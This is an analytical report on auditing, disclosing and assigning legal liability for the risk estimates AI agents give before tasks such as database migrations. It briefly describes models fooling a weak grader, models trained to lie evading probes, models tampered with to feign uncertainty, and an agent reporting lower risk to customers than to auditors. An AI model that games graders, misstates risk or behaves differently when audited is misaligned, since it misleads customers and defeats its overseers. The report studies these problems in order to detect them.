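A model's internal computations may contain a risk estimate that its report leaves out. Researchers can record a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, during jobs with known outcomes. They can then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict failure from those numbers. If a probe could separate routine migrations from difficult ones while the agent reported a 6% risk of failure for both, the agent would have information missing from its report.

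A simpler version of this check uses token probabilities. In Hathidara's simulated household tasks, these probabilities predicted an untrained agent's success much better than its stated confidence did. Mason and Anand got an AUROC of 0.757 from a similar measure. When they used it to choose which answers to check, they caught slightly more errors than with the best text-only methods. However, the measure was misleading for citations, because the models produced invented ones with more certainty than real ones.

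Detectors that work on one kind of lying can fail on another. Asad and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Cooney and others in which detectors based on activations and token probabilities performed substantially worse on models trained to lie than on models told to lie. The trained models are more worrying for an auditor because a customer can't find the cause of the lying by reading the agent's instructions.

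A gap between the probe's estimate and the model's report also doesn't prove dishonesty. The model may hold information about difficulty that it never learned to report, as often seems to happen after post-training. The gap is still useful to an insurer, which could price from the probe's estimate. But outsiders would need the developer's cooperation to read a commercial model's activations.

### Training models to admit faults

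A developer can also train the model to report its own misbehavior. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering, the model receives a second request to list the instructions it should have followed, assess whether it followed each one, and note any uncertainties. A separate reward model grades this confession only for honesty and completeness. The grade does not affect the reward for the main answer, so admitting a shortcut does not lower that reward.

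In tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. OpenAI's definition suggests that this is a share of all responses. If so, the share of violations that the model failed to confess depends on how often it broke its instructions. That share would be about 9% if the model broke them in half of its responses and 44% if it did so in a tenth.

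OpenAI also trained the model with a weak grader it could fool. The model learned to fool the grader with its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate, apparently because admitting the trick was the easiest way to earn the second reward. This suggests that a model can learn to report honestly on work it did dishonestly, which is encouraging for risk reports.

Nearly all the missed confessions came from confusion, such as when instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. An agent might therefore confess that it skipped a comparison of the old and new databases, but not that it misread a date format. A confession also comes after the task is done, which is too late to set a premium, and it doesn't include a probability. It would be more useful to the auditor for finding silent failures. OpenAI calls the research a proof of concept and did not use the method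 in large-scale training.

The rewards are separate only during training. If an insurer used confessions to reject claims, the hosting firm would lose money by asking for them and could stop.

### Proving which model the auditor tested

A firm could show the auditor one model and use another for customers. Publishing the model would let anyone check, but developers rarely want to do that. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the data behind it.

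The firm first commits to a model, which locks in the model without revealing it. The auditor supplies test cases with known answers. The firm then proves that the committed model produced each stated confidence. It sorts the cases into groups with similar confidence and proves that the calibration error in every group is below a public limit. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

Rabanser and colleagues designed this to catch lenders that make a model seem unsure about certain applicants in order to turn them away without openly refusing them. They tested it on models they had trained to show less confidence for a chosen group while still answering accurately.

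| Task | ECE before and after tampering | Error at the targeted confidence level | Time to prove one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | 0.9 → 2.9 points | 11 points | 0.4 seconds |
| Income | 1.1 → 2.3 points | 9 points | 0.7 seconds |
| Age from a photo | 6.7 → 17.3 points | 33 points | 333 seconds |

The loan model's overall ECE stayed low because the tampering affected only about 2% of applicants, but the error at the targeted confidence level was easy to see. The same check would also catch an overconfident model. Detection became less reliable as the researchers removed the affected group from the test cases, so an auditor who tested only routine migrations would learn nothing about difficult ones.

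The main obstacle is the time and data each proof requires. At 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes per photo, proving 1,000 cases would take almost four days and 1.27 terabytes. The leading language models are far larger than this photo model, and an agent may call one hundreds of times during a single migration. The proof also covers only the model's computations, so it can't show that the database the agent worked on was real or that the recorded outcome is correct.

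### Who does the checking

Some of these checks require access that only a developer can grant, and developers began granting more of it in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with the research organizations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

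Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the White House has also secured a commitment from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

None of these arrangements is known to include a check of calibration. The announced terms mainly cover access, publication and internal controls, and they don't promise customers or insurers that anyone will compare stated risks with outcomes. The embedded evaluators could probably do some of this checking, since they may be able to test a model with and without stakes or ask to see its activations. But they examine developers, and the 2% risk estimate that a customer reads also depends on the hosting firm's instructions, permissions and records. The insurer has the strongest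 reason to pay for an audit of the hosting firm. If the firm chose and paid the auditor, the auditor would have the same conflict of interest as a credit rating agency paid by the borrower.

A developer's test results may also not hold in deployment. The firm's customers may have larger databases than the test cases, and a sales incentive may change what the agent reports. An agent or operator that can recognize an audit could report a 6% risk to the auditor and a 2% risk to customers.

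Auditing real jobs avoids much of this problem. Before each migration, the firm could send the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the risk report, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the report. After the 30-day deadline, the auditor would draw 131 jobs at random from the complete list and check their outcomes. The list must be complete because a firm that left out 40 of its 60 failures would show only 20 in 960 migrations, or 2.1% instead of 6%. But a model released last week has no finished jobs to audit, so the insurer would have to rely on tests.

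## Deciding who sees the number, who may rely on it and who pays when it is wrong

Suppose the auditor finds that the hosting firm's agent correctly reports a 2% risk for routine migrations and an 18% risk for difficult ones. Someone still has to decide who gets those numbers. Four groups could each use or misuse them.

| Recipient | What the number allows | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The user (the engineer who runs the agent) | Adding a check or stopping the job | Skipping checks after a low number |
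| The affected party (the customer) | Refusing the job, buying a rehearsal or asking for a guarantee | Treating a rough estimate as exact |
| An insurer or auditor under contract | Setting a premium or testing the reports against outcomes | The firm stops asking for estimates that could hurt it in court |
| The public | Comparing firms | Attackers learn what gets through, and firms turn away difficult jobs |

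Customers have a lot to gain from seeing the number for their own job. Suppose again that a $2,000 rehearsal prevents a $50,000 loss. If 1,000 customers know only that 6% of all migrations fail, they should all buy the rehearsal, which costs them $2 million in total. If each sees the number for their own job, the 750 with routine migrations skip the rehearsal and expect to lose $1,000 each, while the other 250 pay for it. The total cost, including expected losses, falls to $1.25 million.

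A shopper whose order disappears during the migration also bears the risk but could do nothing with the number. The number helps the shopper only if the customer or the engineer acts on it.

Giving the risk estimate only to the insurer may not keep it from the customer. With a 30% loading, the insurer charges $11,700 to cover a $50,000 loss from a difficult migration. A customer who knows the loading can work out the risk as 11,700 / (50,000 × 1.3) = 18%.

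Publishing the firm's failure rate would help people choose between firms. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar choice. In each of ten rounds, participants could make a decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Showing each system's accuracy improved their choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems. But even participants who saw all the quality information delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and did about 20% worse than if they had always delegated.

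Public ratings can also change how firms behave. Erlei and colleagues cite research in which restaurant hygiene grades improved practices, while public report cards in health care led providers to select patients by risk. The hosting firm could likewise cut its published failure rate from 6% to 2% by refusing difficult migrations, without improving its agent. Publishing separate rates for routine and difficult work would remove that incentive.

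### Objections to disclosure, and replies

A report of 2% looks more exact than it is, since rewording the question can shift a model's confidence by several points. Meyer and colleagues warn that people may trust a precise number too much even when such numbers are well calibrated on average. One remedy is to group the scores into a few broad bands. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, propose doing this for an AI system's scores, with boundaries that lead people to better decisions. A customer considering the $2,000 rehearsal needs a boundary at 4%, where the rehearsal starts to be worth its price. A band from 1% to 10% would not help that customer decide. The insurer should still get the exact figures, because a 9% risk costs it almost twice as much as a 5% risk.

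People who see a low number may also stop checking. Arghal and colleagues calculated that if every agent in their game is strategic and the user takes each report at face value, the user ends up worse off on average than with no agent unless at least 64% of the agents have high ability. But withholding the number doesn't stop people from relying on the agent, because they can still judge its confidence from its tone. A safer approach is to set a minimum level of checking for every job and add more checks when the number is high.

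Attackers could use the risk estimates to get forgeries accepted. Suppose a forger can submit invoices to the bookkeeping firm's agent and see the risk it assigns to each. If each version of a forged invoice has an independent 10% chance of scoring below the firm's cutoff, a forger who tries 20 versions has an 88% chance of finding one that does. This is a strong argument against showing risk scores to anyone who submits an invoice, but it applies only weakly to the client or the insurer. The firm could also publish its yearly failure rate, which a forger couldn't use to test a particular invoice.

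The hardest objection to answer is that disclosure discourages firms from finding out the risk. A firm that records an 18% risk and goes ahead has created evidence against itself, so its lawyers may advise it not to ask the agent for an estimate. Insurers don't necessarily prevent this. Trout notes that critics of insurance as a form of regulation cite insurers that encouraged customers to hide information to avoid liability.

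Economists argue that competition can lead firms to disclose their failure rates voluntarily. Suppose three hosting firms have failure rates of 2%, 6% and 18%, and none publishes them. Customers assume the average, about 9%, so the best firm gains by publishing its rate. Customers then expect 12% from the other two, so the 6% firm publishes as well, and customers can infer that the remaining firm is the worst. This works only if customers can verify the rates and publishing costs little. Erlei and colleagues note that sellers often disclose selectively or hide bad news in complicated documents. A customer or insurer can address this by refusing to sign a contract without a report, and a legislature could require one.

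### How people read stated confidence

People are poor at judging a model's confidence from an ordinary answer. In experiments reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read explanations that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o gave for their answers, then estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, while readers' estimates from the ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60.

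Other participants read explanations in which the model said it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, at three lengths. Longer explanations made readers more confident in the answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

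However, the matched wording didn't help people answer the multiple-choice questions. Most had no expertise, so they could tell that an answer was doubtful without knowing a better one. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, participants who rejected the model's answer were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. The hosting firm's customer is in a better position, because they can buy a rehearsal without knowing how to migrate a database.

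How an AI system words its uncertainty also affects how much people rely on its answers. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with the help of an AI system. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the system began with "I'm not sure, but...". An impersonal phrase had a weaker effect.

Numbers and charts did less well in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026). The researchers gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o mini. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers, and three others also saw the model's uncertainty about either the whole answer, each reasoning step or each word.

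| Uncertainty shown for | Participants' accuracy | Agreement with the model | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.7% | 67.4% | 4.25 |
| The whole answer | 61.7% | 65.7% | 4.09 |
| Each reasoning step | 64.6% | 66.9% | 3.96 |
| Each word | 64.8% | 73.0% | 4.16 |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Marking uncertain words made people agree with the model more often. Participants who saw uncertainty figures for each reasoning step clicked on the model's sources for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group that saw no uncertainty figures, perhaps because the display felt like a substitute for checking. Villavicencio and colleagues wanted to test the kind of figures that models usually give, so they didn't select answers with accurate ones. The experiment therefore gives reason for caution about showing unaudited numbers, but it doesn't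 show how people would use an audited 18%.

Even good confidence scores may not improve decisions if people and the AI find the same cases difficult. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier study by Zhang and others in which people sensibly accepted more of the high-confidence recommendations. Their decisions didn't improve, because they also struggled with the cases where the AI had low confidence.

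Feedback and incentives may help more than a better display. In *Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making*, Doula and colleagues (2026) argue that designers should treat stated uncertainty as a move in a repeated game. How people respond to a number depends on what happened when they relied on earlier ones and on what they gain by checking. In a pilot study with 180 participants, people could accept a recommendation or pay to verify it. According to Arghal and colleagues, telling participants after each item whether the recommendation was right, and rewarding them under a scoring rule, roughly halved how often they accepted wrong recommendations without verifying them.

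The pilot kept the assistant's way of reporting fixed, so it doesn't show what happens if an operator skews the assistant's reports once users rely on them. Its method also suits an engineer or insurer, who can learn from many outcomes, better than a customer with a single migration. Customers might do better with a contract that requires a rehearsal whenever the reported risk is above 4%, so that they don't have to interpret the number.

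### When the law protects people who rely on a number

If the firm accurately reports a 6% risk and the migration fails, the service contract determines who pays. The firm is at fault for its report only if it said 2% while its own records pointed to 6%.

In common-law countries, people who lose money by relying on someone else's careless statement can sometimes recover it by suing for negligent misstatement, even without a contract. The main difficulty has been deciding how many people the speaker should be liable to.

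In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants had certified the accounts of a rubber importer that was actually insolvent, and had given it 32 copies to show to others. A lender relied on one and lost its money. New York's highest court rejected the lender's negligence claim. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared exposing accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But the court let the lender pursue a fraud claim, which could succeed if the accountants did not genuinely believe what they had certified.

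English law widened liability for careless statements in *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1963). An advertising agency wanted to know whether a client could pay its bills, and the client's bank gave a favorable reference. The client failed and the agency lost about £17,000. The House of Lords held that a speaker who accepts responsibility for a statement can owe a duty of care to someone who reasonably relies on the speaker's skill and judgment. The agency still lost its case because the bank had given the reference "without responsibility".

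Section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977), an influential summary of US law, takes a middle position. A business that carelessly supplies false information is liable to people who justifiably rely on it, but only if the business meant the information for them or knew that the recipient meant to pass it on to them, and only if they relied on it in the kind of transaction the business had in mind. The hosting firm's customer would qualify, and so would the customer's bank if the firm knew that the customer would use the report to get a loan for the migration. A stranger who found the report online usually would not. When the law requires someone to provide the information, liability extends to everyone the requirement is meant to protect. Mandatory risk reports could therefore create more liability than voluntary ones.

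The firm probably won't escape liability just because an AI system produced the statement. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but the case closely resembles one in which a customer relies on an agent's report.

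Issuing a probability can also lead to liability, as *ABN AMRO v. Bathurst* (2014) shows. Local councils in Australia had bought complex securities to which the rating agency Standard & Poor's gave its top rating, AAA, and lost about 90% of their money. The agency had no contract with the councils, and the bank that created the securities paid its fee, an arrangement that tends to inflate ratings. The agency argued that a rating is only an opinion. The Full Court of the Federal Court of Australia held it liable because the rating also implied that the agency had reasonable grounds for its opinion and had taken reasonable care, and neither was true. The agency had accepted important figures from the bank without checking them.

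The court didn't think Cardozo's fear of unlimited liability applied, because the agency knew that investors in these particular securities would rely on the rating and couldn't easily assess the risk themselves, even though it didn't know the councils' names. The value of the securities also limited the possible losses. A risk report for one migration is similar, since it concerns one customer and a loss of about $50,000. The judgment doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and US rating agencies have often defended their ratings as protected speech.

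The customer would still have to prove that the firm was careless and that the report affected their decision. One failure after a 2% report proves neither. A record of 60 failures in 1,000 migrations, all rated at 2%, would be much stronger evidence of carelessness. A customer who could have bought the $2,000 rehearsal could argue that they would have done so if the reported risk had been 6%, and might recover $48,000, the loss minus the cost of the rehearsal. If the rehearsal cost $5,000, the customer would probably have declined it even at 6%, so the wrong estimate caused no loss.

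### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to declare each system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. High-risk systems include tools for credit scoring, sorting job applications and scoring exams, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known circumstances that could affect the expected accuracy.

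These duties haven't started yet. The EU published an amending regulation on July 24, 2026 that changed the timetable (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The rules will now apply to standalone high-risk systems from December 2, 2027 and to those built into products from August 2, 2028 (Data Protection Report, 2026).

Even then, the rules won't require a risk report. A supplier could declare 94% accuracy for a system that fails on 2% of routine cases and 18% of difficult ones, though it might have to say that difficult cases lower the accuracy. Neither article requires the supplier to test whether the system's stated probabilities are calibrated. The instructions go to the business using the system, so a bank would learn how accurate its credit-scoring tool is, but a loan applicant wouldn't necessarily be told. An agent that moves an online shop's database would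 normally fall outside the high-risk category.

The revised Product Liability Directive takes effect sooner. National laws based on it will cover products placed on the market or put into service from December 9, 2026, under the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, which moved the start date one day earlier. The directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

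The directive would do little for the hosting firm's customer. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that it covers damage to individuals, not companies. This damage includes injury, damage to property and the loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes. Someone who lost family photos because of a defective agent could therefore have a claim, but a shop that lost its orders could not. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) similarly says that companies selling agents under their own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses.

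A false risk report is also unlikely to count as a defective product in itself, because the directive's recitals exclude information from the definition of a product. Under the previous directive, the EU's highest court ruled in 2021 that a newspaper wasn't a defective product even though its health column had advised leaving grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. But a product's presentation affects how much safety people can expect from it, so a low stated risk might help a claimant show that the agent was defective. A high stated risk wouldn't excuse an unsafe agent, because a warning can't make a defective product safe.

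The directive partly addresses the problem of silence. If an injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. A firm could therefore have to hand over its agent's reports. But a firm that never asked for an estimate has none to disclose, so the rule could give firms another reason not to ask. Silence is still a less reliable defense under the directive, because courts can also presume a defect when the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

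A separate AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to sue over damage that AI systems cause through someone's fault, but the Commission withdrew the proposal. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gap this left and the renewed calls for legislation. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers are split over whether to bring the rules back. For now, a business that loses money in Europe after relying on a risk report has to depend mainly on its contract and national law.

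### Warranties, disclaimers and certified estimates

A contract can spare the customer from having to prove negligence. The table compares four ways to settle in advance how far the customer can rely on the 2% report.

| Arrangement | What the customer must show to be paid | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty against failure | The migration failed | The firm may not have the money |
| Warranty that the reports are accurate | Too many of the migrations rated at 2% failed | A customer with a large loss gets little |
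| Report with a disclaimer | Usually nothing is enough | The customer can't safely rely on the report |
| Certified outside estimate | The certifier was careless and knew that customers would rely on the estimate | The estimate is usually an average and may lapse when the model changes |

Under a warranty against failure, the firm pays the customer $50,000 for each failed migration, so it has good reason to check the agent's 2% risk estimate. The customer is well protected as long as the firm is solvent, but in a year when a faulty model update causes 290 failures, the firm would owe $14.5 million.

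A warranty of accuracy is more useful to an insurer. The firm could promise that no more than five of every 131 migrations rated at 2% will fail, which is the limit in the auditor's test. If the firm breaks the promise, it could pay $2,000 per migration, the difference between the expected losses at 6% and at 2%. That would more than cover the $1,700 the insurer loses on average by relying on the 2% estimate. But if the payments went to customers, one who had lost $50,000 would still be $48,000 short.

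A disclaimer makes the firm more willing to share its estimates, but it also means nobody can safely rely on them. Courts don't always enforce disclaimers. In *Smith v. Eric S. Bush* (1989), the House of Lords held a property surveyor liable to a home buyer despite a disclaimer. It found the disclaimer unreasonable because ordinary buyers depend so heavily on such surveys. The EU's directive also bars companies from using contracts to escape the liability it creates. Neither rule is likely to help much in a negotiated deal between two businesses, and individuals can also be left unprotected when their loss is purely financial. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves losses from its AI agent with the customer.

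A certified estimate comes from an independent auditor, who may be liable for carelessness, as Standard & Poor's was. The certificate should state which work and model version it covers, who may rely on it and when it expires. These details matter more once people pass the number on. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) points out that systems often use a confidence figure for one thing, such as a single step, to decide about another, such as a whole run. A customer's bank might similarly read a certified 2% risk for copying tables as the risk of the entire migration.

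The firm could combine these arrangements by having an auditor certify the average failure rate, using the agent's reports to divide that rate among individual jobs, and accepting limited responsibility for the result. For example, it could promise to pay the named customer up to $50,000 for a failure discovered within 30 days, if the reported risk was lower than the firm's records supported. This promise would fix the amount, the time and the class of people who could claim, which meets each of Cardozo's concerns. If the report was accurate and the job failed anyway, the customer would still bear the loss unless they had bought insurance or a warranty against failure.
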